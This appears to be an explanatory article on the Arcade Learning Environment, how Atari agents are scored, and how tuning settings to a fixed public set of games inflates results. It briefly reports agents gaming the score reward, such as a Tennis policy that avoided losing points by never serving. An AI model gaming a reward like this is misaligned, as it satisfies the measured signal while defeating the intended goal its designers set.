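# The Arcade Learning Environment as a general-agent benchmark, and the risk of tuning algorithms to a fixed set of games

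## What the Arcade Learning Environment is and how agents are scored on it

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into tasks for learning and planning programs. Researchers use it as a benchmark by running a learning algorithm on several dozen games and comparing its scores with those of other algorithms. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented it as a test of general ability. The journal version came out in 2013, and researchers have since used the software in hundreds of papers. Because the games are few, public and endlessly replayable, a researcher can keep adjusting an algorithm until it suits these games in particular. Its scores then overstate how well it would do on other tasks.

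### What an agent receives and what it can do

The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console's hardware). Games run at 60 frames a second, and each frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with up to 128 colours. On each turn, the agent (the program that plays) chooses one of 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions (eight directions and centre) with the button pressed or released. The ALE returns a reward equal to the change in the game's score since the last frame. An episode begins with a reset and normally ends when the game is over. Bellemare and colleagues could run the emulator at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times normal playing speed.

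Score is a convenient reward, but a higher score doesn't always mean better play. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would consider the point of the game. In the first benchmark results, the best policy for Tennis was to avoid losing points by never serving.

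The console has only 128 bytes of working memory. The contents of that memory, together with the joystick input, are enough to predict what the emulator will do next. A researcher can give the agent this memory instead of the screen. Bellemare and colleagues tried this and were surprised to find that the agent using memory did no better than the agents that used screen images.

The ALE can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later. This lets a program try a line of play, go back and try another, much as a chess program does. On the game Asterix, a search method of this kind scored 290,700, while the best learning agent of the time scored 987. Exhaustive search is still infeasible, because looking one second ahead at every frame takes about 10^75 simulation steps. The scores that follow come from the ordinary learning setting, in which the agent cannot rewind.

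### Policies, settings and the meaning of "general"

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. The rule it ends up with, which picks an action for whatever it observes, is its policy. Most algorithms look for a policy that maximises a discounted sum of future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away keeps about 37% of its value; with γ = 0.9999 it keeps about 99%. The researcher normally fixes γ before training starts. A quantity of that kind is a hyperparameter, or setting. The learning rate, which governs how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, is another.

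Settings can decide whether an agent learns a game at all. Skiing gives its reward only at the end of a run. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) found that a discount factor of γ = 0.9999 took the earlier agent R2D2 past the human score on Skiing but made it very unstable across the full set of games.

The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015, made the ALE famous. DQN uses a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates, for each action, the discounted future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves the network's estimate towards a better one, which is the reward received plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the best next action. To keep training stable, DQN estimates the value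 of the next action with a second copy of the network that changes less often, and it trains on random samples of stored past experience.

Bellemare and colleagues chose Atari games because they wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent practical problems, and made by an independent party to avoid experimenter bias. The games meet the last requirement unusually well because they were made commercially for human players. They also contain oddities that researchers probably wouldn't have thought to include. For example, predicting where the paddle will go in Atari Pong requires knowing the last 18 actions.

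On this benchmark, "general" describes an algorithm that can learn each game separately from scratch, ideally with the same settings throughout, rather than a single trained agent that plays every game. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) use the same settings for their agent, MEME, on all 57 games but train it afresh on each. This produces 57 policies, and researchers don't expect the Breakout policy to play Pong well.

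Overfitting can therefore mean two things on this benchmark. A trained policy may suit the exact version of the game it learned on and fail when a detail changes. Or an algorithm and its settings may suit the games researchers tuned them on and do worse on other games. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because an algorithm could produce brittle policies on every game and still learn a new game well when trained on it.

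To guard against tuning algorithms to particular games, Bellemare and colleagues chose their algorithms' settings on five games and tested on fifty others. As further precautions, Machado and colleagues later added sticky actions, which make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action, and access to the games' own modes and difficulty levels.

### Frame skipping, frame stacking and reward clipping

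Hardly any agent uses the raw stream of frames and points. With frame skipping, the agent picks an action and the emulator repeats it for several frames, usually four, so the agent decides 15 times a second instead of 60. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the software shrinks the last four frames and gives them to the agent together, which is called frame stacking. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses a typical recent setup, reducing each frame to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale and stacking four, which comes to 28,224 numbers per decision.

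Reward clipping limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Point scales differ widely between games, and clipping lets researchers use a single learning rate for all of them. However, the agent then cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. Benchmark scores still use the unclipped points, so an agent with clipped rewards trains towards a slightly different goal from the one researchers score it on. Some agents don't use clipping. For example, Wayfarer, the subject of Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), learns its value estimates on a roughly square-root scale, which shrinks large rewards but keeps them distinct.

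These choices affect the results. Castro found large differences in DQN's performance when he varied the amount of frame skipping and stacking, when he gave the agent only the joystick actions that have an effect in the game being played, and when he ended training episodes at each lost life instead of at the end of the game. Among popular software libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium leave that last option off by default, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 turn it on, so two papers can both report results for "DQN on Atari" even though they set the agent different tasks.

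### From raw points to a single number

Averaging raw scores across games would be meaningless. A game of Pong ends somewhere between −21 and 21, while the scale of Chopper Command runs to 999,900, as Fan (2021) notes in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*. Researchers therefore rescale each game's score so that random play is 0 and a reference human player is 1:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

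Take Breakout. The standard reference values, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints from the DQN paper, are 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. DQN itself scores 92 in the table that Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) give in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*. So its normalised score is

(92 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 90.3 / 28.8 ≈ 3.14

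or 314% of the human reference. A recent descendant of DQN called Beyond The Rainbow (BTR) scores 613 points, which works out at about 21.

The highest possible human-normalized score varies widely between games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9, and the best possible run −3,272, so a perfect agent would get 13,826.1 / 12,761.2, or 1.08. Perfect play in Pong gets about 1.18, while an agent can reach 20 times the human level in Breakout on the same scale.

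The human baseline also depends on who is playing. The reference player is a professional games tester whom the DQN team employed, so "superhuman" on this benchmark means better than that one tester's average. On Asterix, the tester averaged 8,503 points, while a beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues had recruited a few years earlier averaged 620. DQN's score of 2,803 is about 31% of human level by the professional's standard and more than 600% by the beginner's, though the comparison is rough because the two people played under somewhat different rules. Fan compared the leading agents with human world records and found at least 35 records that the agents had not beaten.

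Researchers want to summarise the 57 normalised scores in one number, and the choice of statistic matters. Suppose an agent scores 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 3, 8 and 60 on eight games.

- The mean is about 9.3, nearly all of it from one game.
- The median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 1.2.
- The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and averages the rest, here 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 3, which gives 1.5.

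A single game can greatly inflate the mean. In the results that Badia and colleagues tabulate, MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game, reached 27,469% of the human score on Beam Rider, which alone adds about 480 percentage points to a mean over 57 games. The same agent did no better than random play on Venture. The median over 57 games is the 29th score in order, so the 28 scores below it could all fall to zero without changing it. The IQM uses more of the data than the median does, but it also leaves out complete failures on up to a quarter of the games.

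Badia and colleagues preferred to cap each score at 1, which is human level, before averaging, so that scores above human level don't raise the average further. Other researchers count the games on which an agent scores above human level, or look at its lowest scores. Kapturowski and colleagues report several of these statistics side by side. In the table, 100% is the human reference, and the 5th percentile shows how an agent does on its worst few games. Muesli, another DeepMind agent, learns a model but does not search with it when choosing actions.

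| Agent | Frames per game | Games above human (of 57) | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 200 million | 49 | 2,856% | 1,006% | 28% |
| Muesli | 200 million | 52 | 2,523% | 1,077% | 15% |
| MEME | 200 million | 54 | 3,305% | 848% | 100% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 51 | 4,998% | 2,041% | 0% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 116% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 4,087% | 1,185% | 119% |

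At 200 million frames, MEME has the highest mean score but the lowest median, and Muesli has the highest median. With larger budgets, MuZero leads on both measures but learns essentially nothing on its worst games. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about which algorithm is best on Atari, depending on the frame budget and summary statistic they choose.

### How much play an agent gets

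Scores mean little without the amount of training behind them. Researchers count it in frames, because episodes differ in length and a good player's episodes often last longer. Two budgets are common. The older one, from the DQN paper, is 200 million frames per game, or 50 million decisions with a frame skip of four. At 60 frames a second that is 3.3 million seconds, a little over 38 days of continuous play. (Castro's paper gives it as 38 hours, which is a slip; Fan's formula gives days.)

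The newer budget, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, on each of 26 games, which is about an hour and fifty minutes of play per game. It is meant to reward algorithms that learn from little experience, and scores are modest as a result. In Breakout, *NASDAQ* (2026) reports 10 points for DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside a learned model of the game, and 17 for the new algorithm the paper introduces. These scores are 29% and 53% of the human reference. Agents do much better on other games, and Castro notes that some already count as superhuman on this budget.

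Kapturowski and colleagues object that a budget of only two hours of play encourages researchers to concentrate on games where rewards are easy to find. In Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it scores its first point, and it may learn nothing in two hours. The objection is a good one, because if nobody can make progress on the hard games, the benchmark in practice tests agents only on the easier ones.

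### The record since 2015

The suite of games on which researchers compare agents has had 49, 55, 57 and 60 games at various times, and researchers calculate the scores they publish in different ways. Badia and colleagues, for instance, report the best score an agent reached during training, while Lintunen and Machado average over the last tenth of training. Published scores are therefore a good guide to broad trends but not to small differences.

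DQN was the first algorithm to reach human level on a large share of the games. Its successor Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN, reached a median score of 231% at 200 million frames and beat the human reference on 40 of the 53 games compared in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021). After that, much of the progress came from training on more frames. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), the largest projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. The extra frames therefore account for roughly half of the pace on a logarithmic scale.

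In 2020, Agent57 became the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games. It shifts between more and less exploratory policies as it learns. It passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Two years later, MEME beat the human reference on every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

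Since then, researchers have turned towards agents that need less computing power and towards the hardest games. Clark and colleagues gave BTR a memory of earlier frames and raised its IQM by 35.6%, which they believe makes it the strongest algorithm that can finish training within a day on one high-end desktop computer. The gain is an average across games, and on Breakout the new version scores lower than plain BTR (509 against 613).

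Wayfarer, from October 2026, targets ten games on which progress has been slow, including Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Skiing. It discovers skills that last for many steps, such as climbing down a ladder, and treats each skill as an additional action. After 200 million frames it matches DreamerV3 and beats Rainbow on these games, but it stays below the human reference, with a median of 0.69, an IQM of 0.65 and a mean of 0.54. Usually the mean is the highest of the three and the median the lowest, but here a few very low scores pull the mean down. No agent in the comparison gets a positive Pitfall! score. Wayfarer works under a tighter restriction than MEME or Agent57, because it learns from a single copy of the game while they collect experience from many copies in parallel.

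*AtariBench* (November 2026) tests general-purpose vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on 20 Atari games. Agents trained separately for each game came first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. These agents represent an older kind of generality, in which one algorithm learns a separate policy for each game. The runs lasted 30 seconds, so they leave out most of what makes the long games hard.

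Many researchers now call the ALE saturated. Castro, who does not want to abandon it, attributes this view to the difficulty of making further gains. By 2020, agents had beaten the human reference score on every game, and an agent that improves from 2,000% to 2,500% of a tester's score in a shooting game has not obviously learned anything new. Agents can still improve on the hardest games under tight training budgets, and against world records. But Castro's main reply is that nobody needed a superhuman Atari player. The scores were meant to indicate which methods would work on other problems, and an agent can keep raising its scores without researchers learning much about which methods those are.

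## Theory: why a fixed, public set of games rewards tuning

If Atari scores are meant to indicate which methods will work on other problems, how researchers obtained them matters. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of how a high score can mislead. Its examples are small tasks such as Mountain Car, where the agent must get an underpowered car up a hill, but the argument applies to any simulator that researchers can run as often as they like. Bellemare and colleagues cite it in the original ALE paper and say their work attempts to address its concerns.

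### The designer and the evaluator

Whiteson and colleagues model an experiment as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who tests it. The evaluator runs the agent in a series of independent trials, records a score for each, and uses the scores to estimate a measure such as the agent's average performance. In most papers the same researchers fill both roles.

In the model, the designer is self-interested and wants the highest score whether or not the agent would perform well elsewhere. Whiteson and colleagues think that bias in real experiments is mostly unintentional, but that if a test holds up against a self-interested designer, an honest one need not worry about biasing the results. For much the same reason, drug trials hide from doctors which patients received the drug.

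Researchers are rarely interested in the score itself, since a program that drives the Mountain Car has no practical use. They report it because they expect it to represent performance over a wider range of conditions, which Whiteson and colleagues call the target distribution. Evaluation overfitting occurs when an algorithm does well in the evaluation but not on the target distribution.

### Overfitting to data and overfitting to an environment

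Data overfitting is the best-known kind. A program that learns to label photographs may memorise the thousand it trained on and then fail on new ones from the same source, so researchers hold some photographs back for testing. Whiteson and colleagues consider this a minor worry in reinforcement learning, because the agent produces its own data by acting and the evaluator can always test it on fresh experience.

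Testing on fresh episodes is less reassuring on Atari than it seems. Machado and colleagues point out that the original ALE is fully deterministic. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same results. A fresh episode may therefore contain nothing new, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions. This defect in what the agent has learned is called policy overfitting.

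Environment overfitting is a defect in a learning algorithm whose designers have customised it so closely to the evaluation environment that it performs poorly in other environments for which they intended it. In an extreme case, a designer who knows the optimal policy for Mountain Car could submit an "algorithm" that follows it from the first step and beats every competitor that actually learns. Nobody would accept such an entry, but the choice of a learning rate or a way of representing the screen can build in a little of the same prior knowledge. Readers therefore can't tell from a higher score whether the algorithm has become better at learning or its designer has come to know more about the test.

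Supervised learning offers some protection against tuning to the test because data are scarce. Many different sources could have produced the same thousand photographs, and the designer doesn't know which one did, so they have to submit a method that would work for a range of them. A simulator removes that uncertainty, because the designer can try a learning rate, look at the score, and try another without limit. Each attempt reveals something about the official evaluation, so the designer may have very little left to learn by the time it starts.

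DQN has 16 settings to tune and Rainbow has 25, not counting those that determine the shape of the neural network, according to *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024). With only two options for each setting, there would be 65,536 versions of DQN and more than 33 million of Rainbow.

### Fitting is not overfitting

Even so, an algorithm need not work on everything. Customising a method to one kind of problem, at the expense of others, is often the best way to solve that kind. It may be the only way under the conditions of the No Free Lunch theorems, which say roughly that no method beats the rest when averaged over all possible problems.

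Whiteson and colleagues therefore distinguish fitting, which by their definition is always desirable, from overfitting, which never is. Fitting means customising an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it. Overfitting means customising it to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution.

Whether a design choice counts as overfitting depends on the target. Suppose a designer builds an agent that looks for small objects moving over a plain background. If the agent is meant for Atari games in general, the choice fits the target. If it is meant for robots with cameras and Atari is only a convenient test, the choice may well be overfitting. A charge of overfitting is therefore incomplete without a stated target, and papers often don't state one.

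### Testing on environments drawn from a distribution

The proposed remedy is to make the target explicit and draw the test from it. Whiteson and colleagues define a generalised environment as a pair

G = (Θ, μ)

where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In a helicopter task from a reinforcement learning competition, for example, every trial has a different wind velocity, which the agent doesn't know in advance. The evaluator samples environments from Θ according to μ and summarises the agent's scores across them.

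To show what difference this makes, they tested tile coding, which divides the range of each measurement (the car's position, say) into cells and learns a value for each cell. The ordinary version must be given the range beforehand. They wrote an adaptive version that stretches its cells when a value falls outside the range seen so far. On a single environment the adaptation is useless, because the designer can find the right range by experiment and set it in advance.

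They then created random variants of Mountain Car and two similar tasks, changing the noise, the scale of the observations and the starting positions. For each method they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 sampled variants, picked the best, and ran it on 100 new ones. The adaptive version clearly beat a version with one fixed range wide enough for every variant, and it roughly matched a "cheater" that received the correct range each time. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they designed the variants to favour adaptation, so the result isn't evidence that adaptive tile coding is good in general. It does show that a test can only reward adaptability if it contains something the algorithm's designer couldn't find out in advance.

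They describe three ways to run such a test. In the open method, the designer knows G and can practise on as many samples from it as they like, and the evaluator then draws new samples for the test. Tuning to any one environment no longer helps. Because G is public and permanent, researchers can compare agents built years apart. However, G may be only a guess at the true target. For example, the designer of a helicopter controller may know little about typical winds and can end up tuning the controller to the guess. Whiteson and colleagues call this "uncertainty overfitting".

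The secret method hides G. The designer gets a fixed set of tuning environments and the evaluator tests on different ones from the same source, so the designer does best to build an agent that would work under any distribution that could plausibly have produced the tuning set. G doesn't have to be written as a formula, as long as someone can supply examples. The secret method gives the best protection, but a neutral third party has to run the tests and keep the secret. That is feasible in a competition, where everybody submits at about the same time, but Whiteson and colleagues think it is probably infeasible for tracking a field over many years.

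The meta-generalised method accounts for the evaluator's uncertainty about the target by using a distribution over generalised environments. The evaluator draws one generalised environment (perhaps with mostly calm weather), tests the agent on a series of environments drawn from it, then draws another (perhaps with mostly gales) and repeats the process. An agent tuned to one distribution of weather will do badly on a different one, so the evaluator doesn't need to keep the test secret. However, the method could require a prohibitive number of trials.

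### How the ALE measures up

The ALE has no agreed G, because nobody has defined the set of games it is supposed to represent or how likely each should be. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that averaging results uniformly over a set of environments amounts to assuming a uniform distribution over that set. For Atari, this would make the 57 games the entire target, which is not what researchers mean when they call an algorithm general.

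The ALE came closest to a real random draw of games at the beginning. Bellemare and colleagues started from the 381 games then listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the ALE, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They picked 50 of these at random as test games. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would evaluate an agent on the test games only once and make no changes afterwards. This procedure resembles the secret method, and it immediately exposed a weak algorithm. DISCO, which tries to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the unseen ones.

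Choosing games at random prevents tuning only if designers don't know which games were chosen. Bellemare and colleagues drew the games once and published the list, and anyone can now train on every game as often as they like.

The Arcade Learning Environment uses games by human designers. A program that generated new games without end would have suited the open method, but it was passed over on the grounds that nobody had yet managed to specify formal classes of environments that were interesting enough. That seems a fair judgement for 2013. However, it limited the supply of games, since the console had only a little over 500 original games and all of them are public.

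Machado and colleagues accept that entirely novel problems would be the ideal test but call this impractical. They warn that methods could overfit to the standard suite because it has only 60 games, and they recommend using separate games for tuning and testing. This is the secret method without a third party, so researchers have to be trusted not to tune on the test games, whereas in some competitions the organisers hide them. The meta-generalised method would take far too much computation. A single pass over 57 games at 200 million frames each is 11.4 billion frames, which would take one emulator about 22 days at 6,000 frames a second, not counting the computation for learning.

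The incentive to tune remains. According to *JAXtari* (2026), the ALE is still the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) write in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that once algorithms become passable on a hard benchmark, the community starts to demand that new work clearly improve on earlier results, and researchers overfit to the benchmark in pursuit of smaller and smaller wins. The same problem arises outside Atari. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) applies the 2011 definition to research on teams of agents, where a single StarCraft benchmark became similarly dominant.

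### Choosing the luckiest of ten settings

When researchers tune separately on each game, part of the improvement they report can be luck. Suppose they try ten settings on each of 57 games, and all ten are equally good. The measured scores will still differ, because the neural network starts from random values and the agent explores partly at random. Suppose also that each setting's measured normalised score on each game varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

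The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The setting that looks best on a game will therefore look better than it is by about

1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.154

Averaging over the suite doesn't remove the error, because it goes in the same direction on every game. The reported average is also about 0.154 too high, although the tuning has produced no real improvement.

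Now suppose the researchers choose one setting for the whole suite. They average each setting's scores over the 57 games before comparing them, so lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. The standard deviation of each average is 0.10 / √57, or about 0.013, and the winner is too high by

1.54 × 0.10 / √57 ≈ 0.020

The inflation is about 7.5 times smaller. Patterson and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran DQN on six small control tasks. With ten or fewer runs per setting, which is common in published work, tuning on each task separately produced several times more bias than choosing one setting for all six.

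*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the general effect for business decisions. Its figures, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019), put the expected disappointment at 0.56 standard deviations for a choice between two equally good options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The disappointment grows slowly after that, so trying twenty settings instead of ten would raise the inflation in the Atari example only from 0.154 to 0.187. It is largest when the options are equally good. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, it drops from 0.85 to 0.22, because the option that looks best usually is the best. Positively correlated errors also reduce it. So 0.154 is an upper estimate for ten settings with that much noise, and the inflation in real experiments will often be smaller.

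The researchers can remove this inflation by discarding the scores they used to make the choice, training the winning settings again with new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random events in a run), and reporting only the new scores. In the example, the expected inflation falls to zero, both for per-game tuning and for a single setting. Patterson and colleagues call this two-stage procedure a reasonable place to start, but note that it wastes computation. It can also understate the algorithm's best performance, because a noisy first stage may pick an inferior setting.

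This kind of luck does the most harm in comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a team tries ten settings per game for its new algorithm and runs an older one with a single default setting. Even if the two algorithms are identical, the new one comes out about 0.154 ahead. Fresh runs would show that this lead was noise, but they would not help if the default setting were wrong for the task. Patterson and colleagues found an example on Lunar Lander, a small landing simulation. DQN with settings tuned for another task looked much worse than a closely related algorithm, and it improved greatly once they retuned it.

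### Settings that really suit one game

Tuning can also produce real improvements that are weak evidence of how well an algorithm will do on new games. A simple example has two games and two settings (A and B), with no noise.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Setting B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Best setting for each game | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A researcher who tunes on each game reports 1.5, while one who has to use the same setting on every game reports 1.0. Retraining the winning settings doesn't change this, because A really does score 1.5 on the first game and B really does score 1.5 on the second. Adkins and colleagues measure how heavily an algorithm depends on tuning by taking the average score with the best setting for each environment and subtracting the average score of the best single setting. Here the difference is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5.

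If a third game is equally likely to resemble either of the first two, and nobody tries out settings on it first, the expected result is 1.0. People should expect 1.5 only if they can tune on the new game too.

Patterson and colleagues measured such drops on their small control tasks, in some cases almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and interpreted a larger drop as more environment overfitting. Under the 2011 definition, that interpretation holds only if the algorithm is also meant to be used on tasks for which nobody will tune it.

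Using one setting for all 57 games is better but does not settle the question, because the researchers still chose that setting by looking at those games. Suppose ten settings are equally good on average over all the games somebody cares about, but each setting's true score on any particular game departs from that average with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently from game to game. The suite is then a sample of games, and some settings will happen to suit the sample. The best of the ten will score about

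1.54 × 0.5 / √57 ≈ 0.10

higher on the suite than it would on games in general. Repeated runs on the same 57 games will reproduce this 0.10 every time, and only new games can reveal it. This is the case for separate tuning and test games. With five tuning games, the same calculation gives an inflation of about 0.34 on those five, but the scores on the test games contain none of it, because those games played no part in the choice.

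### When the goal is to play these games

Tuning on Atari games is legitimate if the aim is to play Atari games, such as building the best possible Breakout player. Whiteson and colleagues say that a score can matter in its own right when the evaluation matches the real problem, and by their definitions tuning to the target counts as fitting. Patterson and colleagues likewise set aside the case in which solving a simulated environment is the final goal.

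But this defence gives up most of what people want from the benchmark. If the 57 games are the whole target, a high score is no evidence about any other task. Castro warns that research focused on performance risks overfitting to benchmarks, and that the resulting techniques may then be hard to carry over to new problems. Learning would also be an odd way to master a fixed set of known games. According to Whiteson and colleagues, the point of learning is to reduce the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, and with a single known environment there is no such uncertainty. The designer could instead use planning, which far outscored learning on Asterix.

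As Patterson and colleagues argue, researchers who optimise settings in a simulator must also treat the search as part of the algorithm and count the computation it uses. Testing ten settings for 200 million frames each takes 2 billion frames per game. On Atari 100k, testing ten settings increases play per game from less than two hours to more than eighteen.

The objection is stronger when it concerns users. An engineer with a good simulator of a factory will try many settings before installing anything, so a score without tuning understates how well the algorithm can perform for that engineer. Researchers should then test the algorithm together with a fixed procedure for choosing its settings, on tasks that were not used to design either. Per-game tuning on Atari could be fair evidence for such a user if the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and counted every frame it used. It would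 be of little help to the operator of a data centre's cooling system (an example from Patterson and colleagues), who may be unable to try even a few settings on the live equipment.

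## Reviews of practice: how researchers chose settings for Atari agents

How well a published Atari score predicts performance on new games depends partly on which games the researchers used to choose their settings. In 2013, the ALE's creators set out a strict procedure for making this choice, but later researchers have followed it only some of the time.

### The 2013 split and the failure of DISCO

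Bellemare and colleagues used Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders as their tuning games. They used these five to refine the design of their agents and to choose the learning rate, the exploration rate, the discount factor and a decay rate that controls how much credit earlier actions get for a later reward. They then ran the final evaluation on the 50 randomly drawn test games. The agents learned every test game from scratch, so the results measure how well the algorithms learn new games, not whether a trained policy would still work if its own game changed.

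All the agents used SARSA(λ), an older relative of DQN, without a neural network, but they represented the game in different ways. BASS records which colours appear in which parts of the screen, and which of these occur together. DISCO looks for moving objects, sorts them into at most ten classes, and records their positions and velocities. The table gives average scores for the five tuning games and for four of the test games on which DISCO did worst.

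| Game | Role | Random play | DISCO | BASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | tuning | 288 | 755 | 860 |
| Beam Rider | tuning | 435 | 563 | 873 |
| Freeway | tuning | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| Seaquest | tuning | 108 | 422 | 665 |
| Space Invaders | tuning | 156 | 239 | 250 |
| Battle Zone | test | 2,920 | 0 | 12,751 |
| Elevator Action | test | 1,041 | 5 | 2,378 |
| River Raid | test | 1,609 | 0 | 1,438 |
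| Time Pilot | test | 3,459 | 0 | 2,300 |

On the five tuning games, DISCO looks like a somewhat weaker alternative to BASS. It beats random play on all of them and averages 78% of BASS's score. On the 50 test games, it scores below random play on 18, compared with seven for BASS. The comparison with BASS matters because some of the test games are hard. For example, neither agent beats random play on River Raid or Time Pilot, but only DISCO averages zero on them over 30 training runs.

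Bellemare and colleagues conclude that DISCO is less robust than the other methods, but they don't trace the cause. The fault may lie in its design as much as in its numerical settings. To explain why detecting objects should help, they use two of the tuning games as examples. In Freeway, everything that moves is either a chicken or a car, and Seaquest has six kinds of object. Even in Seaquest, DISCO mistook a life icon and the oxygen bar for fish. A split between tuning and test games can expose faults in either the design or the settings.

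### Where the settings for DQN and A3C came from

The first DQN paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), reports results on seven games, including the best scores up to that time on six of them. DQN's developers used the same network and settings for every game, which rules out per-game tuning, but they could still have chosen those shared settings by looking at the games in the results. For the 2015 version, they searched informally for settings on Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, because a systematic search would have required too much computation. All five are among the 49 games on which they then reported scores.

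Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) did much the same for A3C in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A3C runs many copies of an agent at once, each in its own copy of the game, and trains one shared network on the data they collect. The researchers used DQN's five games plus Q\*bert to tune the learning rate and a limit on the size of each update. They then fixed all the settings and ran the agent on 57 games, including those six.

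For the other 51 games, this is close to the 2013 procedure. Including the six tuning games in the evaluation probably did little to distort the overall result, since they make up 10.5% of a mean over 57 games. If tuning had added 100 percentage points to the score on each of the six, the mean would have risen by about 10.5 points, which is small compared with the 623% mean of the best version of A3C.

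Mnih and colleagues' comparison of learning speed is weaker evidence. On five games, they plotted DQN as the average of five runs with fixed settings. For the new algorithms, they ran 50 experiments with different learning rates and averaged the best five. Even if all 50 learning rates had been equally good, with normally distributed noise, picking the best five would have put the average about 1.7 standard deviations too high. They disclosed this selection in the caption. They also plotted A3C's scores for 50 learning rates on each game and found that a wide range of rates worked well, which suggests that A3C didn't need careful tuning. However, all five games in that plot are among the six they used for tuning.

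*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced a successor to DQN, argued that nobody could feasibly overfit the Atari games by tuning alone. Its reasoning was that the screens contain so much information, and the games look and play so differently, that a good score with a single fixed group of settings must come mainly from learning. This is convincing against the extreme case in which a designer builds the solution into the program, because a few numbers can't encode how to play 57 games. But most papers compare two algorithms that both learn, and a better-chosen learning rate can decide which one scores higher.

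Double DQN also closely follows DQN's experimental set-up and network design. Borrowing settings limits new tuning, but it also lets the original five games influence algorithms whose designers never searched for settings on those games.

Some researchers make an exception for one game. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same A3C settings on five of six games but changes one constant for Pong, where the researchers found that the new value made learning much more stable. They disclose this minor change, but a reader can't tell whether the default would have failed on games outside the six.

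### Fifty settings for each game

Full per-game tuning departs further from using the same settings for every game. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) presented UNREAL, which trains an A3C agent on extra tasks, such as changing the pixels in each part of the screen and predicting the next reward. They tried 50 random combinations of settings on each of 57 games, for a total of 2,850 training runs for UNREAL and 8,550 including the two other methods in the comparison. Their curves show the average of the best three runs at each point in training. UNREAL reached a mean human-normalized score of 880% and a median of 250%.

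These figures combine gains from luck with real improvement from settings that suit a particular game. With 50 equally good settings, luck alone would put the average of the best three about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. Each run had its own settings and random seed, so readers can't separate the two effects using the published curves.

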